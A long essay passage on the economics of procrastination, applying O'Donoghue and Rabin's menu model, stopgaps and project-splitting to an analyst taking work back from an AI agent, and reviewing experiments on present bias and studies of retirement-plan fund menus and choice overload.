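O'Donoghue and Rabin discuss stopgaps at the end of *Choice and Procrastination*, with the example of a woman who has $10,000 saved for a retirement 30 years away. Her current account pays 1%. She knows of one that pays 6%, and with some searching she could find one that pays 6.2%. Over 30 years the $10,000 would grow to about $13,500 at 1%, $57,400 at 6% and $60,800 at 6.2%. If she thinks she should move the money only once, to the best account, she may leave it at 1% for years while intending to look for that account.

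If she can easily move the money to the 6% account now and switch again later, she may well do so at once. But then she has much less reason to look for the 6.2% account. Each year's delay in finding it cost her about $520 while the money earned 1%, but costs about $20 once the money earns 6%. The tarpaulin has the same effect, since it takes half an hour to put up and then keeps everyone dry.

They conclude that the menu model overstates both how often people do nothing and how often they do the job properly. They base this on what they call preliminary analysis and don't prove it. Their savings example also favors stopgaps, because the 6% account provides nearly all of the possible gain. A stopgap that provides less than half of it can leave a person much worse off.

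The pause button on the analyst's agent is an obvious stopgap. The figures below come from applying the menu model's formulas to the analyst, and are not O'Donoghue and Rabin's own. The only change to the model is that she can do the full return after a stopgap, with the same effort as before, and the stopgap keeps working until she does.

Suppose the agent has begun to make mistakes, so the full return, which takes 10 units of effort, now yields 5 a week. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, the naive analyst would save 3.07 and lose 3.47 by waiting a week. If the full return is her only option, she does it on the first Monday.

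Suppose instead that she can pause the agent and send round the bare totals herself. This takes 0.5 units of effort to set up and yields 2 a week after subtracting the weekly work. Pausing today and doing the full return next Monday is worth 337.0 to her, compared with 336.5 for doing the full return today, so she pauses.

By next Monday the pause already provides 2 of the 5 units, so the full return would add only 3. Waiting another week still saves her 3.07 but now loses her only 2.08. So she waits, that Monday and every Monday after. She ends up with 2 units a week instead of the 5 she would have had without the pause button.

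Under these assumptions, the same happens with other numbers. If a naive person would have done the full job at once, any stopgap that takes some effort and tempts her away from it will also keep her from ever finishing. On the first Monday she preferred setting up the stopgap and waiting a week to doing the full job. On later Mondays the stopgap is already in place, so waiting is even more attractive.

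She would have been better off if the pause had been harder to set up. If setting it up had taken 1 unit instead of 0.5, she would have narrowly preferred to do the full return straight away. A sophisticated analyst would be safe with either version, because she would pause on the first Monday only if she correctly expected to do the full return on the second.

A stopgap can also wear off. Suppose the pause lasts only a week, after which the agent starts up again unless the analyst spends another 0.5 units to pause it again. She then faces the same choice every Monday, and each time she pauses the agent, thinking it will be the last time. A user could therefore keep taking over from an agent temporarily, week after week, without ever taking the job back for good.

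A stopgap is a clear gain for someone who would otherwise do nothing. In the earlier example, the naive analyst never does the full return, which takes 10 units of effort and yields 2 a week. If pausing the agent takes 0.5 units of effort and yields 1 a week, she will do it today. She still won't do the full return, but she gets half of its benefit for a twentieth of the effort.

However, she will skip many stopgaps that would have served her well. She is sure that she will do the full return next Monday, so she counts only one week of benefit from any stopgap. If the benefit is 1 a week, that week is worth 0.69 to her. The limited return provides this benefit but takes 2 units of effort, so as a stopgap it seems not worth the effort to her, and she goes without any benefit for years.

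This changes if the effort she puts into the limited return also counts towards the full one. Suppose after spending 2 units to take back the commentary, she needs only 8 more to resume the whole report. Then the 2 units aren't wasted even if the limited return lasts only a week, since she would just be spending them a week early. She does the limited return on the first Monday, as she did when it was her only option. Spending the last 8 units would add just 1 a week, so she never gets round to it.

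### Returning step by step

Splitting a big job into smaller ones is the standard advice to procrastinators. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2008), in *Procrastination on long-term projects*, examined jobs that a person does in stages and can abandon partway. In their basic model, the job has two stages. The person can do at most one stage per period and gets no benefit until both are complete.

At each stage a naive person compares the effort of that stage with what she would lose by finishing the whole project one period later. She therefore tends to get stuck on the most laborious stage, and the total effort matters much less. When ordinary discounting is negligible, she completes the project only if the effort of every stage is below

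βv/(1 − β),

where v is the benefit per period once everything is done. With a β of 0.7 the limit is 2.33 times v.

For the full return that yields 2 a week, the limit is about 4.7 units per step. The naive analyst never does it as a single job of 10 units, and two steps of 5 are still slightly too big. But if she splits the work into three equal steps and does one a week, she starts on the first Monday and finishes on the third, even with a weekly δ of 0.99. She would do the same if the limited return were still available.

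Uneven steps are more dangerous. Suppose the analyst first has to spend 2 units getting access to the database and finding the old files, and then 8 units relearning how it all works. She spends the 2 units on the first Monday because they are easy enough. The 8 units are above the limit, so she puts them off indefinitely, and the first 2 are wasted. If the 8 units had come first, she would never have started, but at least she would have wasted no effort.

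There is no limit to how much effort a person can waste on a project she never finishes. In the longer working paper, *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (2002), O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a project that needs 1,000 days of moderate effort and then one day of twice the effort. A naive person might work all 1,000 days and then never do the final day. A sophisticated person never starts a project that she won't finish. Someone in between can do worse than either if she knows herself well enough to finish the first stage but not the second.

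Naive people tend to choose bad steps when they divide up a project themselves. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a project takes 12 hours, and a person can work at most 8 hours a day. She wants to do as little as possible today, so she works 4 hours and leaves 8 for tomorrow. Suppose her β is 0.7 and the finished project would be worth 3 hours of effort a day to her. The most she will then do in a day without putting it off is 7 hours, so she never does the remaining 8, though she would have finished if the work had been split into two 6-hour days. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when ordinary discounting is negligible, letting a fully naive person divide up a fixed amount of work as she likes can make her more likely to start, but never more likely to finish. This result is stronger than the one about adding tasks to a menu, where an extra option might do harm or good.

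In *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, Halpern and Saraf (2023) seem to give the opposite advice. They find that the early steps should often be easy and the later ones progressively harder. For a β of 0.7, their formula puts 23% of the work in the first of two steps and 77% in the second. With this split, the analyst would do the first 2.3 units of her full return and never do the other 7.7.

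The two results differ because the models involve different temptations. The person in Halpern and Saraf's model has to reach her goal, but after each step she may switch to a route that looks easier and takes more effort in total. When she considers the first step, she also counts all the work still to come, so that step has to be light. Near the end, little work remains on the original route, so she will accept a harder step. O'Donoghue and Rabin's procrastinator is tempted to wait until next week, and the work still to come hardly affects whether she does. An analyst who might give up on the database and patch the agent's reports by hand could benefit from an easy start, but one who keeps saying "next Monday" needs steps of roughly equal size.

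Halpern and Saraf also assume that it takes no effort to get going again after each step. The analyst would probably need some effort, because she would have to remind herself where she had got to. The three-step plan still works as long as restarting adds less than about 0.9 units to each step. But splitting the job into ever smaller steps would eventually add more effort than it removed.

Forgetting can even be useful. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a project in which a person who pauses after the first stage has to repeat it. For the analyst who has spent 2 units and faces another 8, waiting would now mean repeating the 2 units and finishing two weeks later instead of one, which is enough to make her finish. If the last step took 15 units, it wouldn't be enough, and she would repeat the first stage again and again and never finish.

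None of these projects brings any benefit until it is complete, but taking work back from an AI agent often brings some along the way. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that a person is less likely to finish if part of a fixed total benefit arrives early. This supports their conjecture about quick fixes, since a first step that brings its own benefit works much like a stopgap.

Suppose the first of the analyst's three equal steps lets her take back the commentary, which yields 1 of the 2 units a week straight away. She still does that step on the first Monday. But the remaining two steps would add only 1 unit a week, which lowers her limit per step from about 4.7 units to 2.3, below the 3.3 that each step takes. So she keeps the commentary and leaves the tables with the agent for good, although she would have taken back the whole report if she had got nothing until the last step.

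## Experiments on whether naive people delay more

The analyst's failure to act rests on three assumptions about people: they want to do less work when it is due today than when it is due later, they don't foresee this, and not foreseeing it makes them late. Laboratory experiments mostly support the first assumption, that people are present-biased about effort, but their results conflict on how well people foresee this bias. Two experiments that tested directly for naive delay didn't find it.

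### How strong the bias is, and how well people foresee it

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked 100 people over seven weeks how much dull transcription work they would do at various wages, either that day or on later dates. People chose 10–12% fewer tasks when they had to do them immediately, which implies a β of about 0.83.

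The participants also predicted how much immediate work they would choose on later dates, and their predictions hardly allowed for this drop. Augenblick and Rabin concluded from estimates for each individual that people understood only 9–18% of their own present bias. If β is 0.83, then β̂ is about 0.97 or 0.98.

An analyst with a β of 0.83 and a β̂ of 0.97 would still get stuck, though only just. With δ at 0.99 as before, the full return (effort 10, benefit 2 a week) is worth 154.3 to her if she does it this Monday and 154.5 if she does it next Monday. She is sure she will do it next Monday, so she waits, and she repeats this every week. If the full return took 9 units of effort instead of 10, she would do it straight away.

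More recent work suggests that people know themselves better than this. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment over three consecutive days. They estimated present bias about effort separately from present bias about money, whereas Augenblick and Rabin had assumed the two were equal. For effort, they estimated β between 0.70 and 0.79 and β̂ between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the statistical model, so their participants foresaw more than half their bias. However, the analysis covered only 80 people, and the difference between β and β̂ wasn't statistically significant. The participants also predicted their choices only a day ahead, which is probably easier than predicting them a week ahead.

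Even with this much self-knowledge, the analyst would never do the full return. If her β is 0.70, she never does it when her β̂ is above about 0.73, and the matching estimate of β̂ is 0.80. If her β is 0.79, the threshold is about 0.84 and the matching estimate is 0.88.

People seem to notice present bias more readily in others than in themselves. In an early version of a study by Fedyk, laboratory participants showed virtually no awareness of their own present bias but expected it in the other participants. The analyst's manager may therefore predict better than the analyst herself whether she will start next Monday.

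*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles, all using a method in which people divide money or work between an earlier and a later date. For real effort, the average β was 0.88 across nine studies. But the less precise studies of effort tended to report stronger present bias, which suggests that researchers were somewhat more likely to report results that showed it. The true average for this method may be closer to 1.

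*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) finds a stronger bias. It covers 86 studies of all kinds and estimates β at 0.75 for non-monetary rewards (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86), with no evidence of selective reporting. The 2021 version of the paper had an average of 0.66 for these rewards, based on five studies. For money, the newer estimate is 0.94 after correcting for selective reporting. The 0.75 probably overstates the analyst's bias, because it includes consumption as well as work, and the paper finds that people are less present-biased about effort than about consumption.

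These differences matter a lot in the menu model. The table applies the model's formula to a fully naive analyst who would gain 2 units a week from the full return.

| β | Source of the estimate | She puts off the full return if it takes more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Cerrone and colleagues, lowest estimate for effort | 4.5 units of effort |
| 0.75 | Cheung and colleagues, non-monetary rewards | 5.8 units |
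| 0.83 | Augenblick and Rabin | 9.2 units |
| 0.88 | Imai and colleagues, real effort | 13.5 units |

With a β of 0.88, she would do the 10-unit full return on the first Monday. An option could still stop her from acting, but it would have to take more work. So the examples with a β of 0.7 describe someone at the more biased end of what experimenters find for effort.

Part of the measured bias may also come from the state people are in when they choose. Augenblick and Rabin's participants wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks when asked just after working than when asked just before. In another effort experiment, Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, randomly varied people's state when they chose but kept the delays the same. Zhang's estimate of their time preference differed by up to 44% depending on the state. A tired person may assume that she will be just as tired next week, and a researcher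 could mistake this assumption for a time preference.

The usual methods, however, may make people look more patient than they are. Experimenters often ask for many choices and then carry out one at random, so any particular choice will probably have no consequences. Reddinger (2025) let workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain. If the analyst decides to relearn the database this Monday, she will certainly have to do it, so she may be more tempted to wait than most people in these experiments.

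### Students who preferred to work today

Freeman showed that a person must be at least partly naive if giving her another date on which she could do the work makes her put it off until after that date. In *Task completion without commitment* (2024), Freeman and Laughren looked for this behavior among 82 students.

Each student had to do a batch of transcription chores on one day between Monday and Thursday. Each chore consisted of 40 Greek characters and took about 75 seconds. The students saw many schedules, such as 16 chores on Monday, 20 on Tuesday or 25 on Wednesday. For each schedule they answered "today" or "not today", and if they put it off, they could decide again the next day. One schedule, drawn at random, determined the work they had to do. Students who completed everything received 25 Canadian dollars, whichever day they worked.

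Most students wanted to get the chores over with. Freeman and Laughren concentrate on the 52 students whose schedule didn't let them finish on the first day, because these students' choices could be observed on at least two days. When choosing between two dates, they chose "today" 78% of the time. Even when waiting would have meant fewer chores, they chose "today" 52% of the time. In 43% of cases they preferred 25 chores that day to 16 two days later, which meant about 11 extra minutes of work.

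When students chose between doing 18 chores today and 20 tomorrow, 81% chose the 18. Present bias predicts the opposite, because to somebody with a β of 0.88, 20 chores tomorrow feel like 17.6 today. Freeman and Laughren fitted the β–δ formula to the data and got a β of 1.54, with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.96. They caution against relying on the exact number, but a β above 1 means that future effort weighs more heavily than effort today. An analyst with such a β would never put off a return that she considered worthwhile.

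The reversal that indicates naive delay appeared in only 1–2% of the sets of choices, compared with the 10% expected from random answers. The opposite reversal, which indicates sophistication, appeared in 8–10%, compared with 25% for random answers. But a student who always says "today" can't show either reversal. Freeman and Laughren acknowledge that they found too little inconsistency to learn much about who foresees it. Their result mainly casts doubt on whether people want to put off unpleasant work.

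Freeman and Laughren's result is hard to dismiss, partly because a 2015 experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger used the same kind of transcription and did find present bias, with a β of 0.89. The main difference is that participants in the 2015 experiment could divide the work between two dates, whereas Freeman and Laughren's students had to do all of it on one day. The analyst's choice is more like the students', because the menu model also assumes that a person does a whole task or none of it. So the experiments that support present bias about effort resemble the situation in the theory less closely than Freeman and Laughren's does.

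Of the explanations they considered, Freeman and Laughren think the most plausible is an urge to get tasks started. In the 2015 experiment, people could satisfy this urge by doing part of the work and still leave the rest for later. The students don't seem to have been trying to avoid further decisions, because they were just as eager to finish on Tuesday, which would have spared them 9 choices on Wednesday, as on Monday, which would have spared them 19 on Tuesday. They don't seem to have been afraid of forgetting either, because everyone received an email each morning and had to log in and do one chore every day regardless.

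Another possible explanation is that an unfinished job bothers people by the same amount whatever its size. Suppose that a student's β is 0.83, and that having chores left to do feels as bad to her as 12 extra chores. She will do 25 chores today rather than 16 later, because waiting feels like 0.83 × 16 + 12, or about 25.3 chores. But if waiting doesn't change the size of a job, she will put it off once it takes more than about 70 chores, or an hour and a half. The figure of 12 is invented, but the example shows how one person could rush through a half-hour chore and still put off two days of relearning a database. The students had to come back every day anyway, which Freeman and Laughren point out is a difficulty for this explanation. It works only if the students ignored that when they made each choice.

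The chores also differed from the analyst's job in ways that probably discourage delay. They were short, the students knew exactly what they had to do, and a reminder arrived every morning. A student who waited and then had a bad day could lose the whole $25. The analysis leaves out 19 of the 101 people who attended the introductory session, because they never started or didn't finish, and some of them may have been the worst procrastinators. I doubt the tendency to work "today" would be as strong for a large, vague job with no deadline, but no one has shown that it disappears.

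### Envelopes on three Tuesdays

In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) tested more directly whether naive people finish later, and believed they were the first to do so. Students at Royal Holloway had to put letters into envelopes on one of three consecutive Tuesday evenings. The task was 20 letters on the first Tuesday, 35 on the second and 60 on the third, or about 10, 17 and 30 minutes of work. A week after the last Tuesday, everyone who had done the work received £8.

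Cerrone and Lades estimated each student's β from how she divided money between earlier and later dates, and counted her as present-biased if her β was below 0.95. They had also asked her at the start whether she delayed things she ought to do promptly. They classed the present-biased students who said yes as sophisticated and those who said no as naive.

Contrary to the prediction, the naive students finished earlier. Of the 18 naive students, 13 came on the first Tuesday, compared with 12 of the 31 sophisticated ones. All of the naive students eventually did the work, but three of the sophisticated ones never did. Cerrone and Lades suggest that the sophisticated students had a habit of procrastinating, which made them more aware of the problem and more likely to procrastinate again. When asked about the previous four months, 97% of the sophisticated students and 56% of the naive ones said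 they had put something off.

But it is doubtful that the students classed as naive were naive in the model's sense, which means planning to act early and then not doing so. With the Tuesdays numbered from 1 to 3, these students planned on average to come on date 1.39 and came on date 1.44. The sophisticated students planned on average to come on date 1.90, and those who came did so on average on date 1.86. Both groups predicted their own behavior fairly accurately, so the students who said they didn't put things off may have been right.

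Measuring β with money adds to the doubt, because people show little present bias about money on average. By this measure, 52 of the students were biased towards the future and 49 towards the present. In a 2026 experiment, Cerrone and colleagues found that people who are more biased about effort also tend to be more biased about money, so the measure may still have ranked the students in roughly the right order. But a ranking doesn't show whether they were biased enough about effort to delay this task.

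The model's prediction depends heavily on how much effort each Tuesday required. If effort is proportional to the number of letters, a naive student skips the first Tuesday only if her β is below 20/35, or about 0.57. The naive students had an average β of 0.75, so the model predicts that a typical one would come on the first Tuesday, and most did. But the students also had to get to the lecture theatre. If the trip was as much trouble as filling 40 envelopes, the threshold becomes 60/75, or 0.8, and the model predicts that the typical naive student would wait. Cerrone and Lades leave the trip out of their analysis, so it isn't clear that their result contradicts the model.

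The experiment also lost participants. It began with 162 students, but only 125 provided usable answers about money. Among those who skipped the final survey, 65% hadn't filled the envelopes either. The comparison therefore left out many of the students who put the task off indefinitely, the group the experiment most needed to observe, and we can't know whether they were naive.

### Expecting more free time next week

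People can also put work off because they expect to be less busy later. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, compared this kind of optimism with present bias in an experiment with 209 students. On Monday morning, each student divided ten tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening, and could change the division on Monday evening just before starting. Each task involved moving sliders on a screen and took a little over a minute.

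About 15% of the students moved work from Monday to Wednesday in the first week, and another 15% moved work from Wednesday to Monday, so on average they put off almost nothing. This fits Freeman and Laughren's findings better than Augenblick and Rabin's.

In the second week, Breig and colleagues told roughly half of the students what they had done in the first. If a naive student is present-biased, this may teach her that she will be tempted again, but on Monday evening she will still want to leave the work for Wednesday. If she was instead too optimistic about her free time, she can plan less work for Monday.

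The students showed both kinds of response. Among those who received no information, each task put off in the first week was associated with about a third of a task put off in the second. Among informed students, this link disappeared, as one would expect if they had been too optimistic. But students who had put work off also became willing to do extra tasks in return for making their morning plan harder to change, as present-biased people might once they learn about their bias.

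Breig and colleagues then classified the informed students who had changed their plans in the first week. They attributed the behaviour of 39% to optimism about time, 25% to present bias and 21% to both, while the rest fitted neither explanation. These percentages are rough because they describe only about thirty people, each compared with a single similar student in the other group. The students also misjudged time when no sliders were involved. They went to bed an average of 38 minutes later than planned, and those who were told about this in the second week made smaller errors afterwards.

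Optimism could make an ambitious option harmful too, although Breig and colleagues don't consider a choice between several jobs. In their model, effort becomes more burdensome the more a person has to do that day, so the amount she expects to save by moving a job to a freer day is proportional to the job's size. Present bias likewise makes a naive person see a larger saving from postponing a larger job.

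Suppose the analyst has no present bias (β = 1) but always believes that next week will be quieter, so any job will take her 30% less effort then. She expects that delaying the limited return (effort 2, benefit 1 a week) by a week would save 0.6 units of effort and lose about 1 unit of benefit, so she does it now if it is her only option. She expects that delaying the full return would save 3 units of effort and lose about 2 of benefit, so she waits. When both are available, she plans to do the full return in the quiet week and does neither now. If the quiet week never comes and she keeps expecting it, she never does either.

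The argument about added options therefore doesn't depend entirely on present bias. It holds only if people expect a large job to get easier later, by enough to outweigh the benefit they lose by waiting, and keep expecting this after being wrong. The students in Breig and colleagues' experiment changed their plans after a single neutral message about their past behaviour, so this kind of mistake may be easier to correct than the endless delay in the example suggests.

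### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have tested the menu result by giving people an extra option, a better but more laborious task, and measuring whether they did less. Freeman and Laughren varied the dates for one task, and Cerrone and Lades offered one task on three dates. The recent work by Cerrone and colleagues and by Reddinger measures how people allocate effort, not whether an extra task stops them from acting.

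The existing designs also leave out a central part of the theory. In the menu model, a person gives up a little benefit each week she waits, and she can wait forever. In both experiments on delay, students earned the same payment whenever they finished, and they had to finish within a few days or weeks.

A direct test would compare two groups in a study lasting several months. One group could do a short task that adds a small amount to their final payment for every day that remains in the study. The second group could do either this task or a much longer one that adds more per day, but not both. Both groups could start on any day, would get no reminders, and would regularly say when they expected to finish. If the theory is right and the researchers have chosen the tasks well, more people in the second group should go for weeks without doing either task while predicting that they will soon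 do the long one. If they do the long task promptly or settle for the short one, the added option has done them no harm.

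## Fund menus, retirement plans and choice overload

Without a direct experiment, the closest thing to a large test of the menu result comes from American 401(k) plans, in which employees save part of their pay for retirement before tax and employers often add money. In the plans described here, employees had to sign up and choose among the plan's investment funds. This took effort right away, while the benefit came decades later. Some employers offered many more funds than others. In *How Much Choice is Too Much?*, Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2003) found that employees were less likely to take part when their plan offered more funds.

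### Participation in 647 pension plans

The records came from the investment company Vanguard and covered 2001. The researchers dropped people hired during that year, people under 18, and people who earned less than $10,000 or more than $1 million. This left 793,794 employees in 647 plans. About 71% of these employees participated, which the study defined as contributing something in 2001.

The study estimated how an employee's chance of participating changed with the number of funds in her plan. It controlled for her pay, sex, age, years with the employer and the wealth of her neighbourhood, as well as the averages of these characteristics among the plan's members. It also controlled for the plan's size, how many participants had registered for online access, the employer's matching contributions, whether employees could borrow from their savings, and whether they could buy the employer's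 own shares.

For every ten additional funds a retirement plan offered, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. With all other variables at their averages, the predicted rate was 75% for a plan with two funds and about 60% for one with 59.

Few employees faced menus near those extremes. Iyengar and Kamenica (2010), in *Choice Proliferation, Simplicity Seeking, and Asset Allocation*, used Vanguard's records of the people who did participate and report that 90% of plans offered between 6 and 20 funds, while only 18 plans offered 30 or more. They also note that the one record of a two-fund menu was apparently a coding error, so the 75% describes a menu that probably didn't exist. Going from 6 funds to 20 would lower predicted participation by only 2 or 3 points. An employer's match seems to matter more. By the study's estimates, ten extra funds went with about the same fall in participation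 as a match that was 8 to 11 percentage points less generous.

The estimate is also less certain than a sample of 800,000 employees might suggest, because everyone in a plan had the same menu. Huberman and Jiang (2006) point out in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* that the effective sample for a plan feature is roughly the number of plans. If the main estimate's standard error is right, the true fall could be between about 0.4 and 3.6 points per ten funds.

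Vanguard's data didn't list the funds on offer, so the researchers counted those that at least one participant used. This method could miss funds that nobody picked, especially in plans with few participants. But the error would make menus look shorter where participation was low, so it should hide the effect rather than create it.

The Vanguard result concerns lengthening a menu that already offers a choice. It doesn't show that employees dislike having a choice. *Choice and Other Determinants of Employee Contributions to Defined Contribution Plans*, which used a 1992 survey, found that people contributed substantially more when they could choose their investments.

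### Whether longer menus caused the difference

Employers designed these menus with Vanguard, so the menus weren't randomly assigned. An employer worried about low participation may have added funds to attract more staff, in which case low participation caused the long menu. Employers with short menus may also have explained their plans better, which the records don't measure.

The study's list of controls also omits whether the employer provided a traditional pension. Employees with a guaranteed pension have less reason to save on their own, and Huberman and Jiang report that 62% of participants in the Vanguard plans had one. If employers with traditional pensions also tended to offer more funds, the pensions could have caused some of the fall in participation.

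Other differences between employers could make the true effect larger than the estimate. Staff who know a lot about investing may ask for more funds, and they are probably more likely to save anyway. Iyengar and Kamenica checked for this kind of pattern in their study of how participants invested, and adding controls left their results unchanged or made them stronger. The participation study reports no similar check.

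Another problem is that the records show the menu in 2001, but many employees had decided whether to join years earlier. Someone who declined in 1990 may have been looking at a much shorter list. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues cite a finding that the average plan's menu grew by 21% between 1998 and 2001. Iyengar and Kamenica repeated their analysis of investments with only employees hired in the past year and a half, and got similar results. The participation study couldn't do this properly because it left out the newest employees.

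About 71% of employees contributed in 2001, but about 76% had money in the plan, so at least one in six of those who weren't contributing already had an account. Most of them had presumably picked funds and later stopped paying in, so difficulty in choosing funds doesn't explain very well why they weren't contributing.

A small effect of longer menus is plausible, but the finding is suggestive at best, because employers with long menus may have differed from the rest in other ways that explain it.

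### How a longer menu could cause procrastination

If longer menus did keep people from joining, the menu model is one possible explanation. Suppose a naive employee can choose among five well-known funds. Choosing takes 3 units of effort and brings her 1.5 units of benefit a week. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, joining today is worth 101.0 to her and joining next week is worth 100.8, so she joins today.

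Now her employer adds fifteen funds. She could ignore them, but comparing all twenty would get her a somewhat better investment. Comparing them takes 10 units of effort and brings 1.7 units a week. Doing it today is worth 107.8 to her and doing it next week is worth 109.7, so she plans to do it next week. When next week comes, she puts it off for the same reason, so she never joins.

She could also choose quickly now and switch later, since Huberman and Jiang note that participants can change their investments, though they seldom do. But she would treat the quick choice as temporary and count only one week of its benefit. That week is worth about 1 unit to her, while making the choice takes 3.

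Iyengar (2008), in *The Effects of Choice Proliferation on Retirement Savings Behavior*, argues that because of the tax advantages and the employer's contribution, even someone who picked funds by rolling dice would do better than someone who stayed out. The effort of comparing 59 funds is therefore a poor reason not to join, because nobody has to compare them. A naive procrastinator still doesn't join, because she passes up the quick choice in the belief that she will make a better one next week.

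A week's delay also costs little. Iyengar calculates that a 25-year-old on median pay who joins a retirement plan a year late will have $18,540 less at 60, assuming a 9% annual return. That is roughly $360 for each week of delay, and she won't miss the money for 35 years.

### Conflict between options

People may also put off a choice because they can't decide which option is better. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested this in 1992 by asking students to imagine a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony CD player for $99, 34% of the students said they would wait and learn more about other models. When it also offered a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, 46% said they would wait, and the share choosing the Sony fell from 66% to 27%.

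This looks much like the menu result, since adding a better and more expensive option made people less likely to buy anything. But the students who waited seem to have been unsure whether the Aiwa was worth another $70. They weren't planning to buy it the next day, when the sale would be over. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa at its full price of $105, only 24% chose to wait, perhaps because it made the Sony look like an obvious bargain.

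Conflict is strongest when two options are about equally attractive. The full return is worth nearly twice as much to the analyst as the limited one, so if conflict were the only obstacle, she would start on the full return this Monday.

Conflict is still a serious rival explanation for the pension data. Employees may well struggle to say which of two funds that look alike is better, and a longer menu probably contains more such pairs.

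### Choice overload

Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues explain their result by choice overload, the hypothesis that having more options makes people less likely to choose, or less satisfied with what they choose. They suggest that people with many options feel burdened by the responsibility of finding the best one. They expected the effect to be stronger for pensions than for groceries, because employees can make costly mistakes and need time to compare funds properly.

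In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported setting up a jam-tasting table in a Californian shop with either 6 or 24 flavours. The larger display attracted 60% of the people who walked past, and the smaller one 40%. But 30% of those who stopped at the smaller display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the larger one. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from 6, but were less satisfied with the chocolate they got.

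Present bias can't easily explain the jam result. Buying a jar takes little effort and the reward comes soon, so a naive shopper has no reason to put it off. If the effect is real, something other than procrastination can stop people from choosing when they have many options.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing choice overload. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of virtually zero. The results varied widely, and people who already knew what they liked often did better with more options. The three researchers couldn't identify conditions under which larger sets of options reliably did harm.

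An average near zero could mean that the effect rarely happens, or that large sets help in some experiments and hurt in others. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to sort this out in 2015 with 99 observations covering 7,202 people. They found that overload is more likely when

- the options are complex to compare,
- the decision itself is difficult, for example because time is short,
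- people are unsure what they want, and
- they mainly want to choose with little effort.

Choosing pension funds probably meets most of these conditions. Many employees don't know much about investing, and Iyengar and Kamenica note that the plans' educational materials deliberately avoided recommending particular funds. So we can't infer much about pensions from the near-zero average or from the tenfold difference in jam purchases.

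A 2024 study of online recommendations found that as few as three options can be too many for shoppers, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But in a large experiment on charitable giving, *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) found that more options slightly increased donations.

In one experiment, 2,248 participants each had £2.50 to keep or give away over two rounds, and saw a list of either 5 or 40 British charities in each round. The longer list raised donations by about 4p and had no consistent effect on whether people gave at all. People who saw the longer list found the choice harder and regretted it slightly more, but were more satisfied with it. Letting people divide their gift among several charities raised donations more, by about 23p.

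The experiment was a fairly mild test of overload. All participants had given at least £50 to charity in the past year, and they picked a cause, such as animal welfare, before they saw the list. So they had a better idea of what they wanted than a new employee looking at bond funds. Anyone who preferred to keep the money could also leave before the list appeared, and 150 people did.

Earlier studies of charitable giving also had mixed results. Yeganloo and colleagues cite two studies in which more options discouraged people from volunteering their time, and an Indonesian donation website where people gave most when they saw 3 recipients, less with 8 and least with 10. They also cite a study that tried 16 numbers of options and found no effect on whether people gave.

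The experiment provides little evidence about procrastination because participants had to donate immediately or decline. They couldn't put off the decision and plan to read about all 40 charities next week. The experiment does show that people can find it harder to choose from a long list and still make a choice, at least when they have to decide on the spot.

Overload probably doesn't explain the analyst's inaction, because she has only four options, fewer than the smaller jam display had. She may find the choice difficult for other reasons.

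### A turn to simple options

Iyengar and Kamenica found that many people who are overwhelmed by a menu pick whatever is easiest to understand, rather than picking nothing.

In their first experiment, people on or near Columbia University's campus chose a gamble as payment for answering a short survey. One gamble paid $5 whether a coin landed heads or tails, and the others paid different amounts depending on the result. Of the people offered three gambles, 16% took the certain $5, compared with 63% of those offered eleven.

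The certain $5 was the safest option as well as the simplest, so the second experiment made the simplest gamble the riskiest. It paid either nothing or $10 on the roll of a die, while each of the others had a more complicated list of payments for the six numbers. The share of people choosing the simple gamble again rose, from 16% with three options to 57% with eleven.

The pension records show a similar but much weaker pattern. For every ten extra funds in a plan, participants put 3.28 percentage points less of their contributions into funds that held shares, and were 2.87 percentage points more likely to avoid such funds entirely. This happened even though longer menus contained a higher proportion of share funds. Iyengar and Kamenica admit it isn't obvious why bond and money market funds would count as simpler. Familiarity doesn't seem to be the reason, because a survey found that employees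 knew share funds better than bond funds.

Avoiding complicated options on a long menu may be sensible. A short menu usually contains only the best products, while a long one also includes specialist products that suit few people, such as funds that invest only in precious metals. Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart is safer with an option she understands. On this view, people can infer something about a menu's contents from its length.

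Huberman and Jiang's main finding also suggests that people cope with long menus by ignoring most of the options. The typical participant used three or four funds, however many the plan offered. Each additional fund on a menu was associated with about 0.01 more funds used, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and fewer than 0.5% of participants used every fund available. But the finding covers only people who joined a plan, so it can't show how menu length affected those who didn't.

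If larger menus push people toward simple options, the easy option becomes more popular as the menu grows, which is nearly the opposite of what procrastination does in the menu model. But Iyengar and Kamenica's participants couldn't postpone the choice, and no gamble took more work than another once chosen. People might well take the simple option when they must choose now, but hold out for the ambitious one when they think they can do it later.

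### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed the menu or the circumstances of the choice.

| | Procrastination | Conflict | Overload | Turn to simple options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one option | Can stop her, if it is better and takes much more effort | Can stop her, if it is hard to rank against the others | Has little effect on a short menu | Has little effect on a short menu |
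| One option is clearly the best | She may still put it off | She takes it | She finds it easier to choose | She takes it if she can see that it is best |
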